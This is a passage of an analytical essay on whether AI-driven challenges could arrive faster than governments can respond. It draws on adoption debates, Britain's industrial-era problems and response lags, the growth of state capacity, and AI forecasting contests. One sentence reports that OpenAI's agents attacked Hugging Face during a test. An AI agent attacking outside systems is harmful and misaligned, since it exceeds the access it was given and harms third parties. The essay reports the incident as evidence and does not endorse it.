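Another reply is that capable AI could do some of the work of adoption itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory or retrain its staff, whereas an AI system might rewrite a company's software and teach employees to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and that laws and habits also cause delays. AI could help record some of this knowledge, for example by interviewing staff, but it can't by itself repeal a law or make customers trust a new service.

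*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that societies usually learn to manage new technology by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. In that case, the slow adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would make each challenge take longer to resolve, so more challenges would be open at once. Slow adjustment can therefore spread challenges out in one area and leave them unresolved in another.

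### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Economic data have so far mostly supported the normal-technology view. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in their 2026 essay, found that growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But these figures would look much the same early in a slow adjustment as in the months before a fast one, so they are better evidence about the recent past than about the next few years.

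Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The 2025 guide cites this as evidence of slow adoption, but it also reports that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. That change to the product removed much of the delay at once, without users having to learn anything.

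The break-ins of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a serious challenge arrived without OpenAI releasing the model or anyone outside the company adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is a form of deployment. That would preserve their claim, but it would leave very little time between development and harm.

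METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic also supports the faster view, though it doesn't show that AI can build its own successor or that other industries are adopting AI faster. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Clark describes. By July 2026, Narayanan was making a similar exception. The first point of his talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), defends the framework "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he added that he was not losing sleep over self-improvement.

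On this evidence, adoption will probably stagger some challenges and not others. In one scenario, four of the twelve challenges, such as cyberattacks, need no wide adoption and arrive within four years, while the other eight are spread evenly over twenty years. If each took two years to handle, an average of about 2.8 challenges would be open at once in the busiest part of the first four years, instead of 6, and the chance of four or more at once would be 31% instead of 85%. But if each took as long as the AI Act's high-risk duties, five or six would be open by the end of the fourth year, despite the staggering.

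## The problems that industrialization brought

Britain between about 1780 and 1875 is the closest historical case of one technological change producing many challenges. Machines took over spinning, weaving and threshing, coal and steam drew work into towns, and Parliament had to deal with the consequences for several decades. Enough records survive to estimate when each problem became visible and how long people waited for an effective response.

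| Challenge | Became visible | First effective response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in cotton mills | 1784, fever at a mill near Manchester | 1833, Factory Act with paid inspectors | 49 years |
| Wages that lagged behind output | 1808, cotton weavers ask Parliament for a minimum wage | No law, but average wages were rising by about 1840 | 32 years |
| Demands for the vote | 1819, cavalry attack a reform meeting in Manchester | 1867, many working men in towns gain the vote | 48 years |
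| Machine-breaking | August 1830, Swing riots | Early 1831, troops and courts suppress the riots | Under a year |
| Cholera | October 1831, first cases in Sunderland | 1857, stricter rules for London's water companies | 26 years |
| Factory injury | 1833, a royal commission describes accidents | 1844, owners must fence dangerous machinery | 11 years |
| Early death in large towns | 1838, official reports on fever in London | 1875, local authorities must provide sewers | 37 years |
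| Railway speculation | 1845, railway shares crash | 1868, companies must publish standard accounts | 23 years |

The six challenges that ended with a lasting law took 32 years on average, but the dates depend heavily on judgment. Counting the Reform Act of 1832 would reduce the lag for the vote from 48 years to 13, but that Act mainly helped the middle classes. Machine-breaking could be dated from 1811, when the Luddites attacked textile machinery. The standard for "effective" is also low. Troops stopped the riots of 1830 within months, but the rioters did not get back the work they had lost.

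### From the Act of 1802 to the Act of 1833

Early cotton mills stood beside fast rivers, often far from any town, and owners short of workers took in pauper children as apprentices. In 1784 fever broke out at a mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester. Local doctors reported that crowding and long hours helped it spread, and magistrates resolved to stop sending apprentices to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day.

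A national law took another 18 years. Sir Robert Peel, who owned the Radcliffe mill and whose son later became prime minister, sponsored it. The Act of 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, phased out their night shifts, and required owners to whitewash the walls and provide some schooling. Local magistrates had to appoint two unpaid visitors to check on the mills, but many appointed nobody, and the fines were small.

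Steam engines then let owners build mills in towns, where they could hire the children of local families. These children weren't apprentices, so the limit on hours did not protect them. An Act of 1819 extended protection to all children in cotton mills and banned work under the age of nine, but it still relied on local magistrates to enforce it.

The Act of 1833 followed a public campaign for a ten-hour day and a royal commission on children in factories. It covered most textile mills and cut the working day to nine hours for children under 13. It also created four paid inspectors, who could enter mills and impose fines. They had about 3,000 mills to cover and could not easily prove a child's age, because England did not register births until 1837. The number of young children in the mills still fell quickly, although better machinery was already reducing the demand for them.

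Most of the 49-year lag therefore came after the first law. A government that considered the challenge settled in 1802 would have underestimated its workload for the next three decades.

The lag was much shorter for factory injuries, partly because inspectors were already in place. Unguarded shafts and belts caught workers' hair and clothing, and the inspectors' reports helped persuade Parliament to require fencing in 1844.

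### Wages and "Engels' pause"

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who published a famous account of English workers' poverty in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

Allen explains both phases with a model of investment. The new technology raised the demand for capital, because growing industries needed machines and their workers needed houses, streets and drains. Firms could not easily substitute labour for capital, so the owners of scarce capital earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and from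 then on wages rose along with productivity.

In simulations with this model, inequality does not rise if productivity growth stays at its pre-industrial rate. But wages also barely lag behind output if the population stops growing, because the economy no longer has to equip and house so many extra workers. So even in Allen's account, technology produced the pause only in combination with population growth.

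The figures are in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's own method should give a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%. Estimates of wage growth over the same sixty years range from 12% to 46.5%, depending on which pay and price records the researcher uses. If the highest estimate is right, there was no pause, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates.

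Crafts's more important objection is that labour's share of national income did not fall. Workers spent their wages on bread and rent, while British factories sold cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper. Wages could therefore keep up with the value of what workers produced even if they bought little more food. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of British output instead of the cost of living, labour's share rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landlords.

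Crafts still finds that living standards improved very slowly, with real earnings only 11.6% higher in 1820 than in 1770. He considers this fairly good, because population growth had risen from about 0.36% to 1.13% a year. He estimates that in earlier centuries, that much population growth would have reduced wages by about a quarter. On either account, two generations of workers saw little improvement. It is much less certain that machines were to blame, and they may have kept wages from falling.

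### Early death and cholera in the towns

Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 235,000 in 1841. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, argued that as the largest towns grew, life expectancy in them fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. An official table for 1841 listed life expectancy as 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in rural Surrey.

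Some of the most shocking figures from the time are misleading. The Peel Web, a teaching site, reproduces a table from 1842 in which Manchester labourers died at an average age of 17, compared with 39 in the rural county of Rutland. The average age at death is lower in a town with many young families, even if each person's risk of dying is the same.

The evidence that life expectancy fell is also thin. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that Szreter and Mooney's estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and their estimate for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She agrees that more young children died from the 1830s onwards, but finds the same change in the countryside. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37. In the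 surrounding district, the figure was 86 in 1838–44. The two figures cover different areas, but the population densities were similar.

Child deaths rose in other countries too and stayed high until about 1870. Davenport thinks a more dangerous form of scarlet fever is a likely explanation, since it rose and declined over much the same period. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, a later reply to Szreter and Mooney, Davenport (2021) maintained that there was no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy.

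Towns could still hold back the country's health without becoming less healthy themselves. The historian Robert Woods, cited in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, estimated that life expectancy in large towns was 32.5 years in the 1810s and 33 in the 1860s, while in the countryside it rose from 43.3 to 46.5. As more people moved to the towns, the national average stayed at about 41 for half a century. The evidence better supports this version of the problem, in which industry drew people into towns that were already unhealthy.

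Cholera killed fewer people than everyday diseases but frightened the public far more. It reached Sunderland by ship in October 1831 and returned in 1848, 1853 and 1866. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) found that textile towns had low cholera mortality and that fast-growing towns were at no greater risk, which suggests that factory towns were not the main cause of the epidemics. Towns on coal-bearing ground were at higher risk, so the connection with industry was partly geological.

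In London, an attempt to improve sanitation made the problem worse. Until 1815, the law barred households from connecting their drains to the sewers. After the ban ended, people who could afford flush toilets emptied them through the sewers into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water.

The government's response to cholera in 1831 was temporary. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* (Bastos, 2024) describes how a central board of doctors advised ministers while about 1,200 new local boards fought the epidemic. When it ended in 1832, the government disbanded the central board and let the local boards' extra powers expire. The reformer Edwin Chadwick revived the issue with a report in 1842 that sold more than 100,000 copies, and in 1848 Parliament created a General Board of Health. But the new board could not force a town without a local authority to set one up. Chadwick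 also believed that disease came from foul air, so he supported flushing waste out of houses and into the Thames, which helped cholera spread.

From 1857, water companies in London had to take river water from above the tidal stretch of the Thames and filter it. Davenport and colleagues think this probably prevented further large cholera outbreaks, except in 1866, when a breach of the rules let the disease back in. Deaths from other causes took longer to fall. National life expectancy rose by about 12 years between mid-century and 1914, according to *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910*.

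### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, beating grain loose from the stalk, gave farm labourers up to half their winter income. In the early nineteenth century, machines powered by horses or water began to do this work with far fewer people. From August 1830, labourers in southern and eastern England burned barns, smashed machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents, often in the name of an imaginary leader, "Captain Swing".

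In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers and a set of farming surveys for mentions of the machines, then matched the locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without.

Farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting, and parishes with machines might have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines would be used. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had been no more rebellious than the others before the machines spread.

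This is strong evidence that the machines contributed to the riots. The estimated size of the effect is harder to believe. The soil method implies that each extra machine caused more than six riots, while a direct comparison gives about 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to machines missing from their records, and they did find advertisements for machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. But wheat-growing parishes may also have been more vulnerable in ways the study did not measure.

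The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land and labourers could no longer keep a cow on it. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire and said that someone always throws a match, so the interesting question is why the forest was dry. In the terms used earlier, machines and enclosure were stresses, and the harvest was closer to a trigger.

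Courts passed 252 death sentences after the riots. Bastos adds that the unrest persuaded landowners to support a new Poor Law in 1834, which required people to enter a harsh workhouse to get relief. The law reduced public spending but made losing winter work even worse.

### Railway shares and the vote

Railway speculation is the problem most clearly caused by the new technology, because there were no railway shares before railways. In 1845 investors rushed to buy shares in hundreds of proposed lines, and share prices crashed that autumn. Parliament passed 272 railway Acts in 1846 alone, but companies never built about a third of the track it authorised. Some companies had hidden their weak finances by paying dividends out of capital. Parliament did not require companies to present their accounts in a standard form until 1868.

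The mania may also have helped workers. Allen notes that investment in the 1840s rose above what his model predicts, probably because of railway building. If he is right that workers could not benefit until capital caught up, reckless investors may have helped them benefit sooner.

Demands for the vote predated widespread industrialization. Bastos traces the reform movement to anger at the government after Britain lost its American colonies, when few factories existed. Industrial growth gave the movement new grievances and supporters, and made the electoral system much harder to defend. Until 1832, Manchester, one of the largest towns in the country, had no member of Parliament of its own, while some nearly empty villages had two.

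### War, harvests and the cold summer of 1816

Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. The war raised taxes and food prices and interrupted trade, and when it ended, hundreds of thousands of soldiers and sailors were left looking for work. The Luddite attacks of 1811 and 1812 came during a trade slump and a run of poor harvests. In April 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted, and its dust and gases made the summer of 1816 exceptionally cold. Harvests failed, bread prices rose and protests followed in Britain. But food riots also broke out in parts of France and Germany that had few factories, so much of the distress of those two years would have happened without British industry.

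Some historians attribute the wage stagnation to the same events. In their account, war and bad harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the path of wages without these factors. That shows that the wars were not necessary for wages to stagnate, but not that they had no effect, especially since he fitted parts of the model to the same decades.

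The tests for a common cause give mixed results. Child labour in mills, factory injuries and railway speculation have clear mechanisms and began where the machines were introduced. The Swing riots pass the timing test at the parish level, though enclosure and the weather also contributed. Deaths in towns meet the tests only in part. Cholera and the demand for the vote had separate origins, but industrial growth made both harder to handle.

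The remaining test is whether problems ease when the driver weakens. It hardly applies to mechanization, which never weakened. Problems eased while factories multiplied, so the improvement was due mostly to laws, investment and sanitation. The wars did end, which should have brought calm if they had been the main cause of unrest. Protest continued for decades, but the first few years are a poor test because the crisis of 1816 followed the peace so closely.

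### Is "industrialization" one cause?

These mixed results support the objection that "industrialization" names a period rather than a cause. It covers cotton machinery, coal, railways, factory discipline and the growth of towns, which did not all develop together. Crafts finds that steam power had little effect on the economy's productivity before 1830. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) shows a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden take-off. The threshing machines that provoked the riots did not use steam. The label is so broad that almost anything that happened in nineteenth-century Britain could count as a result of industrialization.

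The best reply is to divide industrialization into parts and ask what each one produced. Spinning machinery made child labour in spinning mills possible, and steam locomotives made the railway mania possible. The parts were also connected, because steam engines moved the mills into towns, and the growing towns then needed coal, railways and drains. On this view, four or five of the challenges still form a cluster, but we can no longer claim that one cause explains all eight.

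The same objection applies to "AI", which covers chatbots, surveillance cameras and software that designs proteins. But AI is more plausibly a single driver, because an improvement to one general-purpose model can affect many uses at once. A better loom did not improve threshing, and threshing machines could have spread even if cotton spinning had stalled in 1800. AI-driven challenges may therefore follow one another more closely than the challenges of industrial Britain did.

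### What the case implies at ten times the speed

Britain's challenges were spread across regions as well as decades. The mills were in Lancashire, while most of the riots took place in the southern and eastern counties. Local magistrates and parish officers did much of the work of dealing with them, so no single group of ministers ever had to handle everything.

Other countries could also watch what happened in Britain and prepare. A Spanish physician whom Bastos quotes went to England to report on cholera soon after it arrived. Prussia restricted child labour in factories in 1839, when its own industry was still small. Observers didn't always learn the right lesson, though. A French law of 1841 relied on unpaid inspectors, as the British Act of 1802 had, and France did not create a paid national inspectorate until 1874. Hamburg hired an English engineer to build modern sewers in the 1840s,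 but its residents were still drinking unfiltered river water in 1892, when cholera killed more than 8,000 people there. The neighbouring town of Altona filtered its water and suffered far less.

With AI, most countries would have less time to learn from a pioneer, because new models spread so quickly.

The lags in the table give a rough idea of what faster arrival would have meant. The first challenge became visible in 1784 and the last in 1845, 61 years later. By Little's law, an average of about 2.5 were open at once between 1784 and 1875, and there were never more than five. If they had appeared ten times as fast, all eight would have arrived within about six years. With the same response lags, every challenge except the riots would still have been open at the end of those six years, and all seven would have stayed open for almost another decade.

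Faster responses help little at first. Even if every response had come five times as fast, all seven problems would still have been unresolved when the last one appeared. Parliament would have had to respond about eight times as fast to settle even one by then, and ten times as fast to keep the overlap at its original level. That would have meant effective factory inspection within five years of the first fever and safe water in London within about two and a half years of the first cholera case.

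Modern governments act faster than Parliament did. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act will take about seven years from proposal to application, roughly a fifth of the 32-year British average. The comparison favors the EU because its seven years are counted from the proposal, while the British average is counted from when the problem became visible.

A tenfold speed-up would have affected the lags differently. The response to cholera was delayed partly because most doctors did not yet accept that it spread through water, and faster science could have shortened that part of the delay. The delay in extending the vote came from people who understood the demand and opposed it. Wages might even have lagged longer. In Allen's model, wages lag because technology improves faster than owners can save and invest, so ten times the technical progress with the same savings would have left workers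 waiting longer.

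## How industrial technology changed governments' capacity

Industrial technology also strengthened governments' ability to respond, but mostly late and indirectly. Governments gained capacity as they learned to collect information, send it quickly and employ people who could act on it, since machines could not inspect mills or draft laws. Historians disagree about how much of this capacity came from industry.

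### Beniger's crisis of control

*The Control Revolution* (Beniger, 1986) makes the best-known argument that industry produced the remedy for problems it had created. Before industrialization, economies ran at the pace of people and draft animals, and small offices could keep track of them. Steam power then moved goods faster than anyone could track or direct them. Beniger calls the result a *crisis of control*, a period in which the technology for handling information lagged behind the technology for using energy.

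Railways were the first businesses to struggle to control their operations. Two trains on a single track are safe only if each crew knows where the other train is, and in 1841 a head-on collision on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts killed two people. The company synchronised its watches, wrote formal rules for decisions and set up three regional offices with clear lines of authority, according to *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blog summary of Beniger's chapter. Railway companies also lost track of freight cars for months at a time. Once railways had become more orderly, other businesses had similar problems. Steelmakers needed records of what each stage of production cost, wholesalers needed salaried managers to keep stock moving, and manufacturers eventually needed advertising to sell everything they could make.

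Beniger dates the start of the crisis to the mid-nineteenth century and the fastest part of the response to around 1900. He lists the telegraph (1830s), the typewriter (1860s), the transatlantic cable (1866) and the telephone (1876). He also counts bureaucracy as a way of processing information, and argues that it works partly by ignoring most information. An official who needs only an applicant's age and income can deal with far more people than one who weighs each family's reputation.

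His argument is mainly about companies, but the American census is a good example from government. Rough Type's *Chaos and control* recounts that the 1870 census covered five subjects and the 1880 census covered 215. By 1887 officials had to start preparing the next census while still tabulating the last one. Herman Hollerith, who had worked on the 1880 count, invented a machine that tabulated punched cards, and the census office used it in 1890. The machine increased the government's capacity, although the government had caused much of the overload itself by adding so many subjects.

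Shalizi admires the book in his review, also titled *The Control Revolution*, but notes that it is almost entirely about the United States and has little on armies, which depend on command and control. Weller and Bawden (2005) apply the book's idea to England between 1830 and 1900 in *The social and technological origins of the information society*, and find two railway crises, one of communication and one of organisation.

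A more serious difficulty is that people in a crisis of control did not always want the remedy. Schwantes's *Disinterest and Distrust* finds that most American railway managers saw little use for the telegraph before the Civil War. They thought it was expensive and unreliable, and that timetables were safe enough. In 1853 fourteen people died at Valley Falls, Rhode Island, after a conductor entered a stretch of single track with four minutes to clear it instead of the required five. *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, also by Schwantes, finds that managers' resistance lasted for decades after the war.

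### MacDonagh's model of government growth

MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, offers an explanation of how British administration grew that needs no new technology at all. It has five steps:

1. Someone exposes an evil that the public finds intolerable. Parliament passes a law against it, but opponents weaken the law first.
2. The law fails, so Parliament appoints inspectors to enforce it.
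3. The inspectors' reports reveal how much is still wrong, and they ask for stronger laws and a central office to supervise the work.
4. Officials stop expecting any single law to end the problem, and instead close loopholes as they find them.
5. Officials gain the power to make detailed rules themselves, and they use research to decide what the rules should be.

MacDonagh worked this out from the trade in carrying emigrants overseas. Parliament limited crowding on emigrant ships in 1803, but the first officer whose job was to protect emigrants started work in Liverpool only in 1833. A much fuller law followed in 1855. Inspectors were a larger change than they may seem today because they tried to prevent offences, whereas the common law, in a phrase MacDonagh quotes from the legal scholar John Willis, "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces".

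The factory laws followed the same course, from the weak Act of 1802 to the inspectors of 1833 and the fencing rules of 1844. Railway safety did too, but stalled for decades partway through. An Act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, inspect railways and collect accident reports. According to the Board's report for 1841, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, in eight months there were 17 collisions in which one train caught up with another, and in the next nine months only five. Between the two periods, many companies had adopted the inspector's advice to install fixed signals, fit better tail lamps and run goods trains to a timetable.

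The Board was judging its own work, and some companies had also begun to hire better drivers. Still, if the risk had stayed the same, there was less than a 1% chance of a fall this large. A very small office probably prevented some deaths within a year through better information and a few sensible suggestions.

But the inspectors could not make companies follow their advice. In January 1861, for example, the Board of Trade sent a report on a collision to a railway's directors for their "careful consideration". Hardly any improvement in brakes came into general use in Britain between 1836 and 1874, according to Catskill Archive's *The Emphasis of Death*. Parliament had passed the first inspection law in 1840, but it made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains only in 1889, after runaway carriages killed about 80 people at Armagh in Ireland.

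### The objection from ideas and politics

MacDonagh gave little credit to political ideas, and other historians soon objected. Parris (1960) agreed that government grew in response to social and economic change, but argued that nobody could understand that growth without the political thought of the time. Jennifer Hart went further, in what Gowan's *The Origins of the Administrative Elite* calls a "vitriolic attack" on a "Tory school" of historians that included MacDonagh. She complained that these historians made reform look like an automatic result of bad conditions and belittled the reformers, especially Jeremy Bentham's followers, who judged laws by how much happiness they produced.

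The factory inspectors of 1833 are evidence for her view, since Edwin Chadwick, who helped design the system, had been Bentham's secretary. Kamenka (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, similarly traces the demand that governments improve public welfare to the Enlightenment and its English heirs, and says that industry intensified it. Children had also worked long hours on farms and in cottages for centuries without Parliament treating this as an evil, so MacDonagh's first step requires a problem that offends somebody's principles.

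The later steps in MacDonagh's model depend less on ideas, because an inspector who sees the same accident every month will want more power whatever he has read. Politicians can still refuse, as Parliament did when it abolished the General Board of Health in 1858, ten years after creating it. The model is therefore most convincing as a description of how an office grows once politicians have decided to have one.

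### Registration and statistics from 1837

Civil registration of births, marriages and deaths began in England and Wales in July 1837. Higgs (1996), in *A cuckoo in the nest?*, argues that its main purpose was to protect property, because heirs needed reliable proof of descent. Historians used to attribute it to religious grievances or doctors' wish for data. The government soon found other uses for the records. William Farr, a statistician at the new General Register Office, tabulated causes of death, starting with the first half-year's returns. In 1854 the physician John Snow used the addresses of people who had died of cholera to compare two London water companies, and found far more deaths among customers of the one that drew from a dirtier part of the Thames.

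The law was weak at first, as MacDonagh's model would predict. Some people refused to cooperate, and penalties for failing to register a birth came only in 1874, according to Bucks FHS's *Dates of Civil Registration*. Factory inspectors also could not use the register to prove that a child was nine until 1846, or thirteen until 1850.

Industrial technology accompanied this addition to capacity but did not cause it. Clerks did the work with pens and printed forms, and industry made their job harder. In 1841 people in the cotton industry gave the census 1,255 different job titles, according to Vision of Britain's *Occupations and Industries*. Machines did not help until 1911, when the British census adopted punched cards, 21 years after the American one. UK Census Records' *The Work and Premises of the Census Office 1840-1919* lists 15 sorting machines, eight counting machines and two tabulators.

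### The telegraph

Of the three additions, only the telegraph clearly came from a new technology, because no change in office routine could have sent a message across the country in minutes. Before the telegraph, ministers sometimes knew less than journalists did. According to Weller's *The Victorian information age*, the Foreign Office occasionally had to ask The Times for the latest news from the Continent when official sources proved unreliable.

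Private companies built the British telegraph network from the 1840s, and the Post Office took over the inland lines in 1870. The 1901 census of England and Wales counted nearly 23,000 people in telegraph and telephone services, a large proportion of them at the Post Office, according to PastPlace's *Occupations (2)*.

The telegraph helped most when ministers already knew what to do and needed to do it quickly, such as moving troops or warning a port about disease. It helped much less with problems like child labour, where the law took decades because people disagreed about it. Weller also doubts that the telegraph was a main influence on how Victorians managed information, which depended more on social concerns and on habits each business or newspaper developed for itself.

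### The civil service after 1854

In 1853 the government asked two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, to report on how it chose its staff. Politicians nominated most clerks, a practice known as patronage. Pay was low. *Running a government department Victorian style* (2013) describes an office where clerks deep in debt stayed away from work and drew colleagues into high-interest loans. Northcote and Trevelyan's 1854 report recommended appointment by competitive examination and promotion by merit.

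Reform was slow because politicians valued patronage. When the cabinet voted on abolishing it in January 1854, the leaders of the Whigs, one of the two main groups in the governing coalition, were solidly opposed. An order of 1855 set up commissioners to certify junior recruits, but it did not change who made appointments, and it left competition optional. MacDonagh considers the order a step backwards. Open competition became the rule in most departments in 1870, sixteen years after the report.

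The number of officials rose quickly after that. Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales, General Report with Appendices* gives the size of the civil service, without telegraph and telephone operators:

| Year | Civil servants in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 1881 | 50,485 |
| 1891 | 79,449 |
| 1901 | 116,413 |
| 1911 | 162,014 |

The total more than tripled in thirty years, while the population grew by about 39%. But the total is a poor measure of the capacity to handle new problems because it includes other postal staff and messengers. Only about half of the people counted in 1911 were officers and clerks.

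Technology accompanied this reform but did not cause it. Industrial growth may have helped to pay for the extra staff, but examinations required no new technology. Gowan treats the 1854 report as a political manifesto for reorganising the central state. The cabinet's division over patronage supports a political explanation better than a technological one.

### How late the capacity came

By the end of 1870, the Post Office ran the telegraph and most departments recruited by examination, but seven of the eight industrial problems discussed earlier had already eased or received an effective response. The exception, early death in large towns, followed in 1875, and the civil service tripled in size only after that. Britain therefore dealt with most of these problems with few officials, many of whom had got their jobs through patronage. Of the three additions, only registration was well established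 early enough to help much, and it owed the least to industrial technology.

More government capacity might have shortened some of the delays. Better statistics in 1831, for example, could have sped up the response to cholera. But a larger civil service would not have persuaded Parliament to give working men the vote.

Some of this capacity existed only because the government had needed it for earlier problems. Factory inspectors appointed to deal with child labour, for example, later reported on unguarded machinery. If child labour and factory injuries had become visible in the same year, there would have been no inspectors to report on either. A government facing several AI-driven challenges at once would have the same difficulty, because it could not set up an office for the first and then use it for the second.

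### What one country's experience can show

Britain's experience shows that a technology can create problems without equipping the government in time to deal with them. It doesn't establish how long the delay has to be, because Britain industrialized first, when its officials had few examples to copy, and the order of events differed elsewhere. Prussia was examining candidates for its senior civil service by 1770, well before it had many factories. The United States became a great industrial power while politicians still handed out most federal jobs, and Congress began to require examinations for some of them only in 1883.

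The comparison is also weaker because industrial machines did little mental work. The telegraph carried messages and Hollerith's machine counted holes in punched cards, but people still did the reading, judging and drafting. AI can do part of that work, and officials could use a new model the day it is released to everyone else, rather than waiting forty years for an equivalent of the punched card. Governments could therefore gain the capacity to handle a new problem much sooner than Britain did.

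However, waiting for tools caused only part of the British delay. The census office kept counting by hand for two decades after Hollerith's machine was shown to work in America, and railway companies left good brakes unused. Civil service reform did not depend on any invention either, since China had selected officials by competitive examination for centuries before 1854.

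## What AI adds to decision-makers' capacity

A government that learns of a new danger has to take several steps before it has an adequate response in place. The table uses the sale of made-to-order DNA as an example and lists, for each step, the kinds of evidence that AI can help.

| Step | Example | Evidence that AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Officials learn that AI models can help design a dangerous virus | Forecasting contests |
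| Understanding | Scientists estimate who could make one, and how soon | Forecasting contests, trials in government offices |
| Generating options | Staff draft rules for companies that sell DNA | Trials in government offices, automated research |
| Consulting | Ministers hear from companies, laboratories and other countries | Mostly proposals |
| Deciding | The legislature votes | Mostly proposals |
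| Carrying out | Companies install software that screens orders | Automated research |
| Checking | Inspectors place test orders | Automated research |

Only the automated research measured whether a response worked. The contests measured the accuracy of forecasts, which officials need before they decide, and the office trials mostly measured how long writing tasks took.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI systems (bots) and its best human forecasters (Pros). From January to April 2026, it asked ten Pros and ten bots the same 99 questions, on subjects ranging from elections to epidemics. The bots were those that had done best on other questions, and they could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compared the teams' accuracy.

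| Contest | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the bots and the Pros tied. The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The summer gap, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far too small to distinguish from chance. However, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

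In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew much the same conclusion from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although teams do better. It also suspects that the AI systems lean on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds some support for this suspicion, finding that no forecaster on ForecastBench with enough results to test reliably beat the market price that came with the question.

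These objections are fair, but they matter much less for the Metaculus contests, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. Good Judgment praised those contests for keeping the human forecasts up to date and cited the Pros' large lead over the bots, but that lead almost disappeared in 2026.

If a bot is about as accurate as a Pro, its main advantage is speed. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A ministry with six open challenges could have new AI forecasts on all of them every morning. Hürriyet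 Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes some systems that also write their own questions and then answer them, which might alert officials to a challenge nobody had thought to ask about.

Ministers, though, mostly need to know what would happen if they did one thing instead of another, and AI has been weaker at this. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this, but expected it to improve gradually. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, cities that hire more police may go on to have more crime because they hired them in response to rising crime. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, where researchers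 can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among a series of underestimates by both people and machines. AI progress is probably the worst subject to get wrong for a common-cause cluster, because the expected date of every challenge depends on it.

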